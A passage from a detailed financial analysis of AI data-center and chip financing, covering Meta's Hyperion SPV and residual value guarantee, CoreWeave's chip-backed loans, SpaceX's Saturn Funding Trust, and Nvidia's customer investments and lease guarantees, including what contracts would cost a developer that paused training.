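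An SPV called Beignet Investor LLC sold $27.3 billion of bonds to pay for the project. *Study*, by the newsletter writer findvalue23, says that a second company below Beignet, Laidley, will own the campus, and that Meta's 20% stake is in Beignet. But Meta described the bonds as part of the money Blue Owl raised, which suggests that Beignet is on Blue Owl's side and that Meta's stake is in Laidley. Meta is not the borrower in either account.

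The bonds raised more than $21.6 billion, which is Blue Owl's 80% share of the cost. The extra money probably goes toward interest, which will come to about $6.5 billion before Beignet starts receiving rent in June 2029.

S&P rated the bonds A+, one grade below Meta's own rating, but they yielded 6.58% when Beignet sold them, closer to what high-yield borrowers paid at the time (Sharon Goldman, 2025, *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new investment*). The investment firm PIMCO was the main buyer, and BlackRock bought more than $3 billion. Beignet will repay the principal gradually until May 2049 rather than all at once at the end.

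Meta took on much of the construction risk. findvalue23, who draws on S&P's analysis, reports that Meta must cover costs beyond 105% of the budget. If the campus cost $30 billion, Meta would pay about $1.65 billion of that. It must also pay full rent from June 2029 even if the buildings are late, though it would receive credits toward later bills.

Each building has a four-year lease, which Meta can renew four times for a total of 20 years. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its first-quarter report to regulators, puts the rent for the first four years at $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year. If Beignet pays only interest until 2029 and then makes equal yearly payments to bondholders for 20 years, each payment will be about $2.5 billion. The rent would cover that about 1.2 times, before running costs. MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), an unsigned compilation on the deal, relays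 a lower estimate of 1.12 and says lenders to power plants without long-term customers typically want at least 1.4. Bondholders accepted such low coverage because they were relying on Meta.

### The guarantee behind the short leases

Meta's first leases end in 2033, when Beignet will still owe most of the money, so Meta has guaranteed the campus's residual value. If Meta leaves and the campus is then worth less than a minimum stated in the contract, Meta pays the difference. The minimum starts at about $28 billion, slightly more than the campus will cost, and falls over time. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation and is subject to other conditions that Meta hasn't published.

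Meta described its payment as capped, but its later filings show that the cap is the whole gap between the campus's market value and the guaranteed minimum. The cap therefore gives Meta little protection, because Meta would owe the full minimum if the campus became worthless. Before those filings, commentators had to guess at the cap, and MBI Deep Dives' *The coming debt deluge?* supposed that it might be 80% to 90% of the cost.

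MBI Deep Dives compares the arrangement to a synthetic lease, an older technique in which a tenant signs a short lease on a building but guarantees most of the building's value. The tenant accounts for the building as a renter would but bears much of an owner's risk.

Meta's guarantee persuaded lenders. Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that the guarantee set off a bidding war among them. According to The Information, S&P's analysts considered the project itself fairly risky but gave it a high rating because of Meta's backing.

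### If Meta left after four years

Suppose Meta decides in 2033 not to renew any of its leases. With equal yearly payments, Beignet would still owe about $24 billion. Meta hasn't published how fast the guaranteed minimum falls, so assume it has fallen to $25 billion. The table shows what would happen at different market values.

| Market value of the campus | Meta's guarantee payment | Total from sale and guarantee | Left after repaying $24bn of debt |
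|---|---|---|---|
| $30bn | $0 | $30bn | $6bn |
| $20bn | $5bn | $25bn | $1bn |
| $15bn | $10bn | $25bn | $1bn |
| $0 | $25bn | $25bn | $1bn |

As long as the minimum stays above the debt and Meta pays, bondholders get all their money back whatever the campus is worth. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan estimates that the minimum stays above the debt throughout, according to MTS. *The Clocks on One Building* (Perera, 2026) reports S&P's more cautious conclusion that the guarantee would repay the remaining debt in most plausible cases.

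In the third row, Meta would have spent $12.3 billion on four years' rent and another $10 billion on leaving. If it had borrowed the same $27.3 billion and built the campus itself, it would now owe $24 billion on a site worth $15 billion, a loss of $9 billion. Renting has hardly reduced Meta's loss, but it has reduced its possible gain, because four-fifths of the owners' profit would go to Blue Owl's funds if the campus rose in value.

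Meta would also have less control over the timing than an owner, who can keep an empty building and wait for a better market. Perera writes that the contracts are designed to start a sale promptly and deliver the guarantee money soon afterward, even if the sale hasn't finished. Meta might have to pay $10 billion in the same year it decided it needed fewer data centers.

Renewing would only postpone that payment. Another four years would cost $12.3 billion if the rent stayed the same, and Meta would face the guarantee again in 2037, with a lower minimum. Staying would make sense only if Meta could put the campus to good use.

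### What the flexibility is worth

The right to leave every four years has some value because nobody knows what kind of data center AI will need in the 2030s. The $27 billion covers buildings, power, cooling and network connections, but not chips, which Meta will presumably supply. Moody's reports in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026) that the main equipment in a data center typically lasts four to six years. So when a lease comes up for renewal, the tenant is also deciding whether to fill the building with new chips, which could cost more than the rent.

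Without the guarantee, Meta could leave in 2033 without paying anything. The guarantee makes leaving cheap only if the campus has kept its value, in which case other companies want data centers and Meta probably does too. Leaving would cost the most in a slump, when Meta would be most likely to want to. Even then, Meta could replace 16 more years of rent, about $49 billion at the present rate, with a single payment that can't exceed the guaranteed minimum.

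The deal's dates matter more than its total for whether Meta can afford to be cautious. Until 2029 the deal leaves Meta with more money to spare, because Blue Owl's side is paying $21.6 billion of construction costs that Meta would otherwise have had to fund. After that, the rent is a fixed obligation. If Meta paused training for six months in 2031 because a model looked dangerous, it couldn't use its right to leave until 2033, so it would pay about $1.5 billion for the campus over those six months even if it had no other use for it.

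Meta can afford these payments. Its business brought in $32.2 billion of cash in the first quarter of 2026, so the half-year's rent equals about four days of cash flow and the $10 billion guarantee payment about one month's. On its own, Hyperion gives Meta little financial reason to cut short a pause. The same contract would constrain a sponsor with Oracle's finances much more.

### Why the debt is not on Meta's balance sheet

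US accounting rules ask three separate questions about Hyperion, and Meta's answer to each keeps the obligation off its balance sheet for now.

A tenant records a lease as a liability when the lease begins, at the discounted value of the payments. Before that, it only has to disclose the commitment in a note to its accounts. Hyperion's $12.31 billion is therefore part of the $182.88 billion of leases that Meta had signed but not begun at the end of March 2026. When the Hyperion leases begin in 2029, Meta will record four years of rent. It has to add the renewal periods only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a probability above 70%.

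A company normally records a financial guarantee at its fair value from the start, even if it will probably never have to pay. But a tenant records a residual value guarantee inside a lease only if a payment is "probable", which requires both that the lease will probably end and that the building will probably be worth less than the guaranteed minimum. Meta judged that a payment was not probable, so it did not record the guarantee.

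The two tests leave a gap. Suppose Meta thinks there is a 60% chance it will renew in 2033 and a 40% chance it will leave. Renewal isn't reasonably certain, so the later rent doesn't count, and leaving isn't probable, so the guarantee doesn't count either. Yet Meta will have to do one or the other, and either could cost it billions of dollars. Moody's made this point about Hyperion.

A company that controls another company, such as an SPV, must consolidate it, meaning add its assets and debts to its own accounts. Owning most of the shares is the usual sign of control, but some companies are controlled through contracts. Accountants call these variable interest entities. A company must consolidate one only if it has the power to direct the activities that matter most to the entity's results and also stands to lose or gain significantly from them.

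Meta puts its maximum exposure to loss at $45.99 billion. The first three amounts in the table come from its 10-Q, and the last is the remainder.

| Part of Meta's maximum exposure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed minimum at the start | About $28bn |
| Rent for the first four years | $12.31bn |
| Value of its 20% stake so far | $2.37bn |
| Construction money it has still to put in | About $3.3bn |

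The total is slightly more than Meta could lose, because the minimum will have fallen by the time Meta has paid four years of rent.

Meta avoids consolidation because it concluded that it doesn't have the power to direct the activities that matter most, which it identified as finding new tenants for the campus and selling the buildings. This is defensible if the main uncertainty is what happens after Meta leaves. It looks weaker if Meta stays for 20 years, since nobody would then need to find a new tenant. In the meantime, Meta manages construction, runs the property and is the only occupant. TecnoAndroid's *Hyperion* reports that The Wall Street Journal questioned the conclusion on similar grounds and also cited Meta's responsibility for delays and overruns.

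Meta had $58.7 billion of long-term debt in March 2026, and consolidating Beignet's bonds would have raised that debt by nearly half.

### What the auditor and rating agencies said

EY, Meta's auditor, accepted the company's conclusion without reservation but listed it as a critical audit matter, a label for judgments that were especially difficult to audit. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion column in a bond-market magazine, quotes EY calling the work "especially challenging" and argues that another auditor could reach a different conclusion on a similar deal, so other companies can't count on the same treatment.

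Rating agencies don't have to follow a company's accounts when they estimate what it owes, and here they disagreed with each other. S&P added nothing to Meta's debt for the guarantee. It cited "significant headroom" between the guaranteed minimum and an independent appraisal of the campus, according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026). Beignet had hired S&P to assess the deal, though borrowers commonly pay for their own ratings.

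Moody's, which didn't rate the bonds, criticized the accounting in a February 2026 report. It said it would probably add to its measure of a company's debt when the reported lease liability was lower than the cash the company was likely to pay. David Gonzales, one of the report's two analysts, told IFR that the accounting was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction". He objected to what the rules allow companies to leave out, but didn't accuse Meta of breaking them.

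The agencies may disagree less than this suggests. MTS reports that S&P will count eight years of rent as Meta's debt from 2029, twice as long as the first leases. At $3.1 billion a year, that is almost $25 billion before discounting, not far below the SPV's total debt. They differ more over the guarantee. Moody's has the better argument there, because an appraisal made while companies are competing for data centers is weak evidence of what the campus would sell for after its only tenant had decided to leave.

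### Moved risk or hidden debt

Hyperion was arguably an honest transfer of risk. Its lenders are large professional investors who could read the contracts, and they received a higher yield than Meta's own bondholders. Meta held $81.2 billion in cash and securities in March 2026, so it was not hiding financial trouble. It disclosed the leases, the guarantee and its maximum exposure in the notes to its accounts.

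Critics reply that very little risk moved. An analyst at a large bank told IFR that technology companies "simply want to get the cost of building these projects off the balance sheet". Shin argues in *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* that the industry has forgotten a lesson of the 2008 financial crisis, when risks that banks had moved off their balance sheets returned to them. Meta pays for large overruns, pays rent on unfinished buildings and makes up most of any fall in the campus's value. Beignet's lenders depend mainly on Meta's ability to pay, as they would if they had bought Meta's bonds.

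The critics are right that Hyperion's bonds are close to being Meta's own debt for most of the period to 2049. An estimate of Meta's fixed obligations should therefore include either the likely rent or the likely guarantee payment. But "hidden" is too strong a word, because Meta reports the commitment every quarter. The greater danger is that investors compare companies by their headline debt, which excludes this commitment. According to ChannelWise, S&P has said that joint ventures, SPVs and residual value guarantees are making credit analysis more complex.

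Meta seems to have paid extra for the accounting treatment. Beignet's bonds soon rose from 100 cents on the dollar to as much as 110, according to highyieldharry in *Credit's role in the AI Buildout*. The rise gave the first buyers a paper gain of up to $2.7 billion and suggests Beignet could have borrowed at a lower rate. Meta's rent has to cover the interest, so Meta bears most of the extra cost.

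Despite the auditor's warning and Moody's criticism, Meta announced another such venture in July 2026. It is with BlackRock, for a campus in El Paso, Texas, and has nearly the same terms (Meta, 2026). The bond details in the table come from IBTimes UK's *Meta Pays 7.5% on $12.5 Billion Data Centre Debt* and MTS.

| | Hyperion, Louisiana | El Paso, Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | About $27bn | About $14bn |
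| Owner of the other 80% | Blue Owl funds | BlackRock funds |
| Borrower | Beignet Investor | Sopaipilla Investor |
| Bonds | $27.3bn, due 2049 | $12.5bn, due 2048 |
| Yield at sale | 6.58% | About 7.5% |
| Gap over US government bonds | 225 basis points | About 288 basis points |
| S&P rating | A+ | A+ |
| Rent begins | 2029 | 2028 |
| Guaranteed minimum at the start | About $28bn | About $13bn |

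Investors charged about 0.9 of a percentage point more for El Paso than for Hyperion, which comes to about $115 million a year on $12.5 billion. Roughly two-thirds of the increase came from a wider spread over government bonds and the rest from higher government rates. S&P rated both deals the same and Fitch rated El Paso one grade higher, so the agencies' view of the structure hadn't worsened. Investors wanted higher returns for lending to AI projects of any kind, and Hyperion's own bonds had fallen to about 96 cents on the dollar by the time of the El Paso deal.

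The two guarantees start at about $41 billion combined. They would tend to fall due together, because a fall in demand for computing, or a technical change that made one campus obsolete, would probably lower the value of both campuses.

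## Loans and leases secured on AI chips

Hyperion's bonds don't pay for the chips that will go inside the buildings. Companies that buy chips often use a chip-backed loan, which is secured on the chips and usually also on the contract under which a customer pays to use them. Chips lose value much faster than buildings, so lenders want to be repaid in about five or six years instead of twenty.

The neocloud CoreWeave depends on these loans. It began in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner, bought a large stock of Nvidia chips early and later switched to renting them out for AI, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). Its customers include OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft.

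### How CoreWeave borrows against a customer's contract

In a delayed-draw term loan, lenders commit to a total and the borrower takes the money in stages. A customer such as Meta first signs a contract to rent computing from CoreWeave for several years. CoreWeave then sets up a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), which takes out the loan and draws on it to buy the chips. Once the chips are running, the customer's payments go first to the lenders, and CoreWeave gets what is left. If all goes to plan, those payments repay the loan by the time the contract ends.

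How much lenders will advance depends on the customer. In *CoreWeave*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found that under one of the company's older filed loan agreements, lenders advance 90% against one class of contract, reportedly Microsoft's, and 75% against another, reportedly OpenAI's. If the percentages apply to the price of the chips, CoreWeave needs $100 million of its own money for every $1 billion of chips it buys for Microsoft, and $250 million for every $1 billion for OpenAI.

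In March 2026 CoreWeave announced an $8.5 billion loan. Moody's rated the loan A3, three grades above the bottom of investment grade, although the rating agencies place CoreWeave itself below investment grade. The company could draw about $7.5 billion at first and the rest once the equipment was running steadily. In May it borrowed against contracts with two weaker customers, and in August against a group of shorter contracts. The table compares these loans with the one CoreWeave completed in December. SOFR is an overnight lending rate commonly used as the base rate for large US loans.

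| Loan | Amount | Customers | Interest rate | Moody's rating | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $8.5bn | Reportedly Meta | SOFR + 2.25 points, or about 5.9% fixed | A3 | 6 years |
| May 2026 | $3.1bn | Two companies below investment grade | SOFR + 4.50 points | Ba2 | About 5.5 years |
| August 2026 | $2.6bn | Various AI, financial and technology companies | SOFR + 5.50 points | Ba2 | About 5 years |
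| December 2026 | $4.35bn | Meta | Benchmark rate + 3.00 points | Not reported | 6 years |

CoreWeave is using the December loan to buy Nvidia chips for a data center in Dalton, Georgia, that will run computing work for Meta. The money is held in escrow and released as CoreWeave buys the chips. Meta has committed to spend $14.2 billion with CoreWeave through 2031, according to *CoreWeave Lines Up a $4.5 Billion Meta-Backed Loan at 7%* (Faisal, 2026). Investors placed more than $10 billion of orders, which let CoreWeave cut the rate by a quarter of a percentage point from the level first discussed. They paid 98.75 cents for each dollar of debt, so CoreWeave received about $4.30 billion and owes $4.35 billion.

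Even with that demand, CoreWeave's margin over the benchmark was 0.75 percentage points higher than in March, which adds about $33 million a year in interest on a loan of this size.

### Why the loans cost less than CoreWeave's bonds

Early pricing talk put the December loan's yield at 7% to 7.5%, while CoreWeave's unsecured bonds due in 2031 yielded more than 16%, according to UA.News' *SpaceX raises $44B for Nvidia chips through SPV* (2026). Meta had just sold five-year notes paying 5.85%. The rate discussed for CoreWeave's SPV was therefore much closer to Meta's than to CoreWeave's own.

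The main reason is that Meta's payments will repay the loan, and Meta is far less likely than CoreWeave to run out of money. The SPV also repays the principal gradually, so the lenders have less to lose each year, whereas most bondholders get their principal back only on the final date. The lenders can also take the chips if payments stop.

The loan agreements also protect lenders with cash traps, which are clauses that stop the SPV from passing leftover cash to its parent when something goes wrong. In several of CoreWeave's loans, one trigger is a breach serious enough to let the customer end its contract. In the March loan, CoreWeave's own bankruptcy is another trigger.

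The lenders still carry some of CoreWeave's risk, because CoreWeave has to install the chips and keep them running. Cape Fear Advisors point out that under the filed agreement Meta pays for services it receives, and can recover its prepayments if a delay lasts long enough. If CoreWeave failed before the Georgia site was ready, Meta's excellent credit would be of little use to the lenders. That risk may partly explain why the loan's expected yield was 1.15 to 1.65 percentage points higher than that of Meta's notes.

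These arrangements leave CoreWeave's other lenders worse off. Suppose a neocloud owns $10 billion of chips, owes $8 billion through SPVs and owes another $3 billion on unsecured bonds. It fails, and the chips sell for $9 billion. The SPVs' lenders get their $8 billion back, and the bondholders share the remaining $1 billion, or 33 cents on the dollar. If all the lenders had equal claims, each would recover about 82 cents. As a company puts more of its good contracts into SPVs, its bondholders can expect to recover less if it fails, so they demand a higher yield.

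A guarantee from the parent company can further weaken the position of the parent's bondholders. CoreWeave has guaranteed all or part of every chip-backed loan that Cape Fear Advisors examined, except the March loan. If the chips behind a guaranteed loan sold for too little to repay it, the SPV's lenders could claim the shortfall from CoreWeave, in competition with its bondholders.

Bondholders do gain something from the cheaper loans. If CoreWeave paid 16.5% instead of 7.25% on $4.35 billion, it would owe about $400 million more in interest each year, leaving that much less to pay bondholders and everyone else.

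### CoreWeave's interest bill

CoreWeave's debt more than tripled in a year, to about $42.7 billion in early December 2026. In the second quarter it paid $640 million of interest, almost a quarter of its $2.6 billion revenue. Asianet Newsable (2026) reports that interest had risen 140% in a year and that the company expected to pay $860 million to $940 million in the third quarter.

About $15 billion of CoreWeave's debt falls due through 2028. Repaying it out of earnings looks impossible on current plans, since analysts expect the company to spend about $46 billion in 2027 and use up more than $27 billion of cash. It therefore faces refinancing risk on its old debts while raising new money to grow. It also rents buildings for 12 to 15 years, but its long customer contracts last four or five, so it will need new customers to cover the rent after those contracts end.

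CoreWeave says it is meeting its covenants, and it has disclosed no cash traps. Its chip-backed loans are safer for the company than a single large bond would be, because customers' payments reduce the balance every year.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX competes with CoreWeave, said in October that debt markets had closed to companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centers. He predicted bankruptcies and mergers among more than 200 neoclouds, according to Infobae's *SpaceX alquilará chips de Nvidia por USD 40.000 millones* (2026). CoreWeave's December loan shows that he overstated the problem, at least for a neocloud with a contract from Meta, though he may be right about neoclouds without such a customer.

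### When a loan exceeds the value of its chips

Suppose an SPV borrows $800 million to buy $1 billion of chips and repays $160 million of principal a year. Whether the chips would cover the remaining debt after a default depends on how fast they lose value.

| End of year | Loan still owed | Chips' value if it falls 30% a year | Chips' value if it falls 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $800m | $1,000m | $1,000m |
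| 1 | $640m | $700m | $600m |
| 2 | $480m | $490m | $360m |
| 3 | $320m | $343m | $216m |
| 4 | $160m | $240m | $130m |
| 5 | $0 | $168m | $78m |

If the chips lose 30% of their value each year, they always cover the loan, but with only $10 million to spare after two years. At 31%, they would be worth less than the loan at that point. At 40%, the loan exceeds their value by $40 million after one year and $120 million after two.

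The gap costs the lender nothing as long as the customer keeps paying. But if the customer went bankrupt after two years in the 40% case, the lender would lose a quarter of the $480 million it was still owed, plus the cost of removing and selling the chips. A bankruptcy and a fall in chip prices could easily happen together, because a collapse in demand for AI would hurt the customer and flood the market with used chips.

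CoreWeave told investors that the December loan would cover more than 90% of the spending it was meant to finance. In the example, a $900 million loan repaid over five years would still have $720 million outstanding after one year, more than the chips would be worth even at the slower rate of decline. Lenders who advance that much must be relying mainly on the customer for repayment.

### How long chips keep their value

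Companies have to estimate a chip's useful life because depreciation spreads its cost over the years they expect to use it. Moody's uses a range of four to six years. On $1 billion of chips, the yearly charge would be $250 million over four years or about $167 million over six. Choosing six years instead of four adds $83 million a year to reported profit for the first four years but brings in no cash. It would also leave the chips on the books at $667 million after two years, well above either resale value in the example.

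Sceptics doubt that AI chips will stay in use for long, because each new generation does more work for the same electricity. They argue that where electricity is scarce, an owner may replace a chip that still works because a new one would earn more in its place. SpaceX expects to start receiving Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, in early 2027, when many of the chips behind CoreWeave's loans will be only a year or two old.

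Defenders reply that older chips can do less demanding work, such as answering customers' questions with a finished model, and that somebody will rent them while computing is scarce. SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, went further and claimed "less than one-year payback periods" on the company's AI infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Financing Deal With Apollo*. If that is right, a chip earns back its cost long before its age matters. But Johnsen was promoting a financing deal, and a quick payback at 2026 prices doesn't show what a chip will earn in 2029.

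Some lenders have already bet that the chips will have a longer life. CoreWeave's August loan runs for about five years, but the contracts behind it average only three. If the SPV repaid the loan in equal yearly amounts, it would still owe about $1 billion of the $2.6 billion when the average contract ended. CoreWeave called this gap a sign of lenders' confidence in the long-term value of Nvidia's chips. But the lenders' margin was one percentage point higher than on the May loan, which had the same ratings. Some of the difference may reflect the different customers or a worse market, but lenders evidently saw a risk in having to find new customers for three-year-old chips.

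CoreWeave's prices give a rough forecast of what computing will cost. On its third-quarter call, the company said it charges more than $40 million per megawatt a year on short contracts and $20 million to $25 million on contracts of four or five years. A customer who signs for five years pays the same price throughout, so the lower figure should partly reflect how much both sides expect computing to cost later. If the yearly price starts at $40 million and falls by a constant percentage, it must fall 24% to 36% a year to average $20 million to $25 million over five years.

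That range includes the 31% at which the chips in the example stop covering the loan. Resale values would probably fall at least as fast as rents, since an older chip also has fewer years left to earn rent. But CoreWeave has good reasons to discount long contracts even if it expects steady prices, because they guarantee sales and make it easier to borrow. The decline it actually expects is therefore probably smaller. CoreWeave's prices are not strong evidence for either side, but they suggest that an $800 million loan against $1 billion of chips leaves little room for error if the customer fails.

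### SpaceX's Saturn Funding Trust

SpaceX, which also develops the Grok AI models, has used a lease to obtain chips on an even larger scale. An SPV called Saturn Funding Trust sells bonds to investors and passes the money to a company managed by the investment firm Apollo. That company buys about $47.3 billion of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and related equipment and leases them to SpaceX, whose rent repays the investors. Saturn planned to issue $40.2 billion of securities as part of a $43 billion to $44 billion financing package.

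Saturn sold about $32 billion of bonds in November 2026. The amounts and coupons below come from the German market report *SpaceX Anleihe* (2026). The Class B rating is preliminary.

| Class | Amount | Coupon | Final year | Moody's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-2 | About $4.4bn | 7.666% | 2031 | A3 |
| A-3 | About $25.2bn | 8.259% | 2033 | A3 |
| B | About $2.6bn | 8.759% | 2033 | Baa1 |

SpaceX will receive the chips in batches, each with its own lease of about five years. Every quarter it will pay one-twentieth of the amount financed plus interest, according to secwatch.observer's *SpaceX commits to ~$40B GPU finance lease with Apollo-managed entity* (2026), an automated summary of SpaceX's filing. One-twentieth of $40 billion is $2 billion. At the A-3 bonds' rate, interest would add a little over $800 million a quarter at first, and $8 billion to $9 billion over the life of the leases.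 The early rent of about $2.8 billion a quarter would be more than a third of the $7.56 billion in revenue that SpaceX's AI business had in the third quarter of 2026.

Moody's rated the Class A bonds one grade above SpaceX itself. Moody's and another agency, KBRA, based their ratings partly on a "hell-or-high-water" clause. Tom's Hardware's *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* explains that the clause makes SpaceX pay rent even if the chips break or become obsolete, and that SpaceX must also pay to run them. 聯合新聞網's *SpaceX發債320億美元買輝達晶片 銀行先設防* reports that SpaceX must pay even after a natural disaster. Investors also depend less on what the chips are worth at the end because they are due to get their principal back in less than four years, according to El Cronista's *El sueño espacial de Musk choca con sus prestamistas*.

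Saturn's investors depend on a single company, SpaceX, as Moody's stressed. SpaceX has a strong position in rocket launches and satellite internet, but S&P saw an "unclear monetization path" for its AI business when it first rated the company in June, according to Cloonan's *SpaceX’s strength in space, connectivity supports initial credit ratings, firms say*. The lease gives the investors a claim on all of SpaceX's revenue, so revenue from rockets and satellites can pay for the chips if revenue from Grok falls short.

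Investors valued the structure less than the rating agencies did. The A-3 bonds yielded about 8.3%, compared with about 7.2% for SpaceX's own bonds due in 2031, even though the A-3 bonds had the higher rating. CoreWeave's secured debt is cheaper than its bonds because Meta's payments back it. Saturn's debt has chips as collateral, but the payer is still SpaceX. Investors were also unfamiliar with such deals and had lost money on earlier SpaceX bonds, according to Davis Hebert of the research firm CreditSights.

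The difference of 1.1 percentage points on $25.2 billion costs SpaceX about $280 million in the first year. In return, SpaceX gets another source of money and briefly keeps the debt off its balance sheet. KBRA expects it to record the liability once the leases begin, which should be in the first half of 2027.

El Cronista reports that lenders also tried to forbid SpaceX from launching Saturn's chips into orbit, where it wants to build data centers, because they could not recover the chips after a default. SpaceX says it plans to use them on the ground, but it is unclear whether the final contract requires this. Tom's Hardware compares the deal to an aircraft lease, but the chips might be close to worthless by the end of a five-year lease, while a repossessed aircraft can often fly for many more years.

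Saturn may become a model for other developers. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone had already led a $36 billion deal in the summer to buy processors and lease them to Anthropic, with backing from the chip designer Broadcom.

### What idle chips cost

CoreWeave says that 98% of its revenue comes from take-or-pay contracts, so a developer that paused training would generally still have to pay for the capacity it had reserved. CoreWeave's lenders have no reason to object to a pause as long as those payments continue.

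Lenders have more reason to object if the developer asks to pay less. In one of CoreWeave's older loans, which reportedly covers an OpenAI contract, any amendment that cuts the contract's value by 3% or more triggers a provision called the Amortization Tracker, which appears to concern the pace of repayment. On a $10 billion contract, a cut of $300 million would trigger it. CoreWeave might want to help a customer through a six-month pause but hesitate because of its lenders.

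Most of the ways customers can end their contracts depend on a failure by CoreWeave. OpenAI can cancel an order and recover unused prepayments if an event outside CoreWeave's control delays the computing by 30 days, but OpenAI's own decision to pause would be unlikely to qualify. Some contracts also become cancelable over time, which led CoreWeave to reclassify $1.9 billion of customers' prepayments in the third quarter.

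A developer that wants to be able to stop paying within a year can sign a shorter contract, but at a higher annual price. At CoreWeave's prices, 100 megawatts would cost more than $4 billion a year on a short contract, compared with $2 billion to $2.5 billion on a long one. Part of that difference reflects the current shortage of computing.

SpaceX would have to keep paying the rent on Saturn's chips during any pause in training Grok, though it could let cloud customers use them. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for chips at SpaceX's Colossus data centers, according to the SpaceX prospectus quoted in Willison (2026). It can leave with 90 days' notice, so stopping would cost it at most about $3.75 billion. If SpaceX offered a customer the same terms on Saturn's chips and the customer left, SpaceX would have to pay the rent without that income until it found another use for the chips.

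## Nvidia's investments in its customers and guarantees of their leases

The investors who pay for CoreWeave's and SpaceX's chips bear the risk of a default, but Nvidia now takes on some of that risk for a growing number of customers. In the six months to July 26, 2026, it spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to the quarterly report Nvidia (2026) filed in August. By November it had also guaranteed up to $118 billion of its partners' obligations, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026).

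### How a seller can finance its customers

Vendor financing is money or credit that a seller provides to help a customer buy its products, as when a car maker lends a driver the price of a car. In AI it takes four main forms.

| Form | What the seller does | When the seller loses money | Most it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Lends the customer money, or lets it pay late | The customer doesn't repay | The loan and the unpaid interest |
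| Share purchase | Buys part of the customer | The shares fall in value | What it paid for the shares |
| Capacity promise | Agrees to buy computing that the customer can't sell to others | Demand is weak and the seller has no use for the computing | The agreed price |
| Guarantee | Agrees to pay a landlord or lender if the customer doesn't | The customer defaults and the landlord or lender can't recover enough elsewhere | The limit in the contract |

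A seller pays cash at once when it makes a loan or buys shares, but a capacity promise or guarantee may cost it nothing for years. It can therefore take on a lot of risk without reducing its cash balance.

Nvidia lends mainly by giving customers time to pay. It usually expects payment shortly after delivery, but it gives some investment-grade customers between 90 days and a year to pay for large data centers. Customers owed it $63.1 billion at the end of July, or about 60 days of sales. By October 25 they owed $81 billion, according to *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026). That was about 64 days of sales, so they were taking only slightly longer to pay. Five direct customers owed 70% of the July total. Direct customers include server makers, so the debtor isn't always the AI company that will use the chips.

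High profit margins limit what a seller can lose on vendor financing if its products would otherwise have gone unsold. Nvidia's production costs were about 25% of its revenue in the July quarter. Suppose it lends $1 billion to a customer that spends all of it on Nvidia chips and repays nothing. If nobody else wanted those chips, Nvidia loses the $250 million it spent making them. If another customer would have paid cash for them, it loses $1 billion. While chips are scarce, the loss is closer to $1 billion. Vendor financing therefore makes most sense for a seller that expects demand to weaken, or whose customers lack something other than chips, such as electricity and buildings to house them.

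### What Nvidia has promised OpenAI

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent, a plan that usually isn't binding. OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as the systems came into use. Nvidia acknowledged that there might never be a final agreement (Zuhair, *NVIDIA Says There's No Guarantee OpenAI Will Proceed*). In December its finance chief, Colette Kress, confirmed that the companies still hadn't signed one (Fortune, *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal 'still' isn't*, 2025).

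Nvidia never committed to investing the $100 billion in OpenAI. Instead, it agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI shares in 2026, as part of the startup's $122 billion funding round. In August it guaranteed leases for OpenAI in Ohio and bought shares in the landlord, SB Energy.

| Nvidia's support | Announced | Agreed by contract | Paid by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent, September 2025 | Up to $100bn | Nothing | Nothing |
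| OpenAI shares, 2026 | $30bn | $30bn | Up to $30bn |
| Ohio lease guarantees, August 2026 | Up to $105bn | Up to $105bn | Nothing |
| SB Energy shares, August 2026 | $1.5bn | $1.5bn | $1.5bn |

The announcements add up to $236.5 billion, but Nvidia has paid at most $31.5 billion. The exact amount is unclear because Nvidia groups OpenAI with other private companies on its balance sheet. Its net purchases of shares in all of these companies were $31.0 billion in the six months to July, barely more than the OpenAI purchase alone. It had also committed to buy another $18 billion of shares by January 2027, and some of that may be for OpenAI.

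The share purchase gives OpenAI the most financial slack because it brings in cash without adding debt. The Ohio guarantees provide no cash, but they help OpenAI rent a campus that lenders might otherwise refuse to finance. The rent will be a fixed obligation for up to 20 years.

### The Ohio guarantees

SB Energy, owned by SoftBank, is developing the PORTS Technology Campus in Pike County, Ohio. The campus could eventually supply 8 gigawatts of computing, four times the planned power of Meta's Hyperion. OpenAI will rent the buildings. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) reported a 10-year lease, but Nvidia's filing lists a 20-year lease for each building.

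Nvidia has guaranteed leases on nine buildings with a combined 4.25 gigawatts. The guarantees support the sites, their electricity and the buildings without the chips, which the industry calls land, power and shell. Each guarantee generally begins only when its building is ready and the lease starts. Nvidia expects the first to begin in its 2029 fiscal year, which starts on January 31, 2028. Its exposure will then grow to a maximum of $105 billion as more buildings open, and shrink as OpenAI pays its rent.

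If OpenAI failed in 2027, Nvidia would probably owe nothing on unfinished buildings, and SB Energy and its lenders would bear the loss. In August SB Energy had not yet decided how much to borrow, according to Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026), but people with knowledge of the plans expected it to combine shareholders' money with project loans and perhaps bonds.

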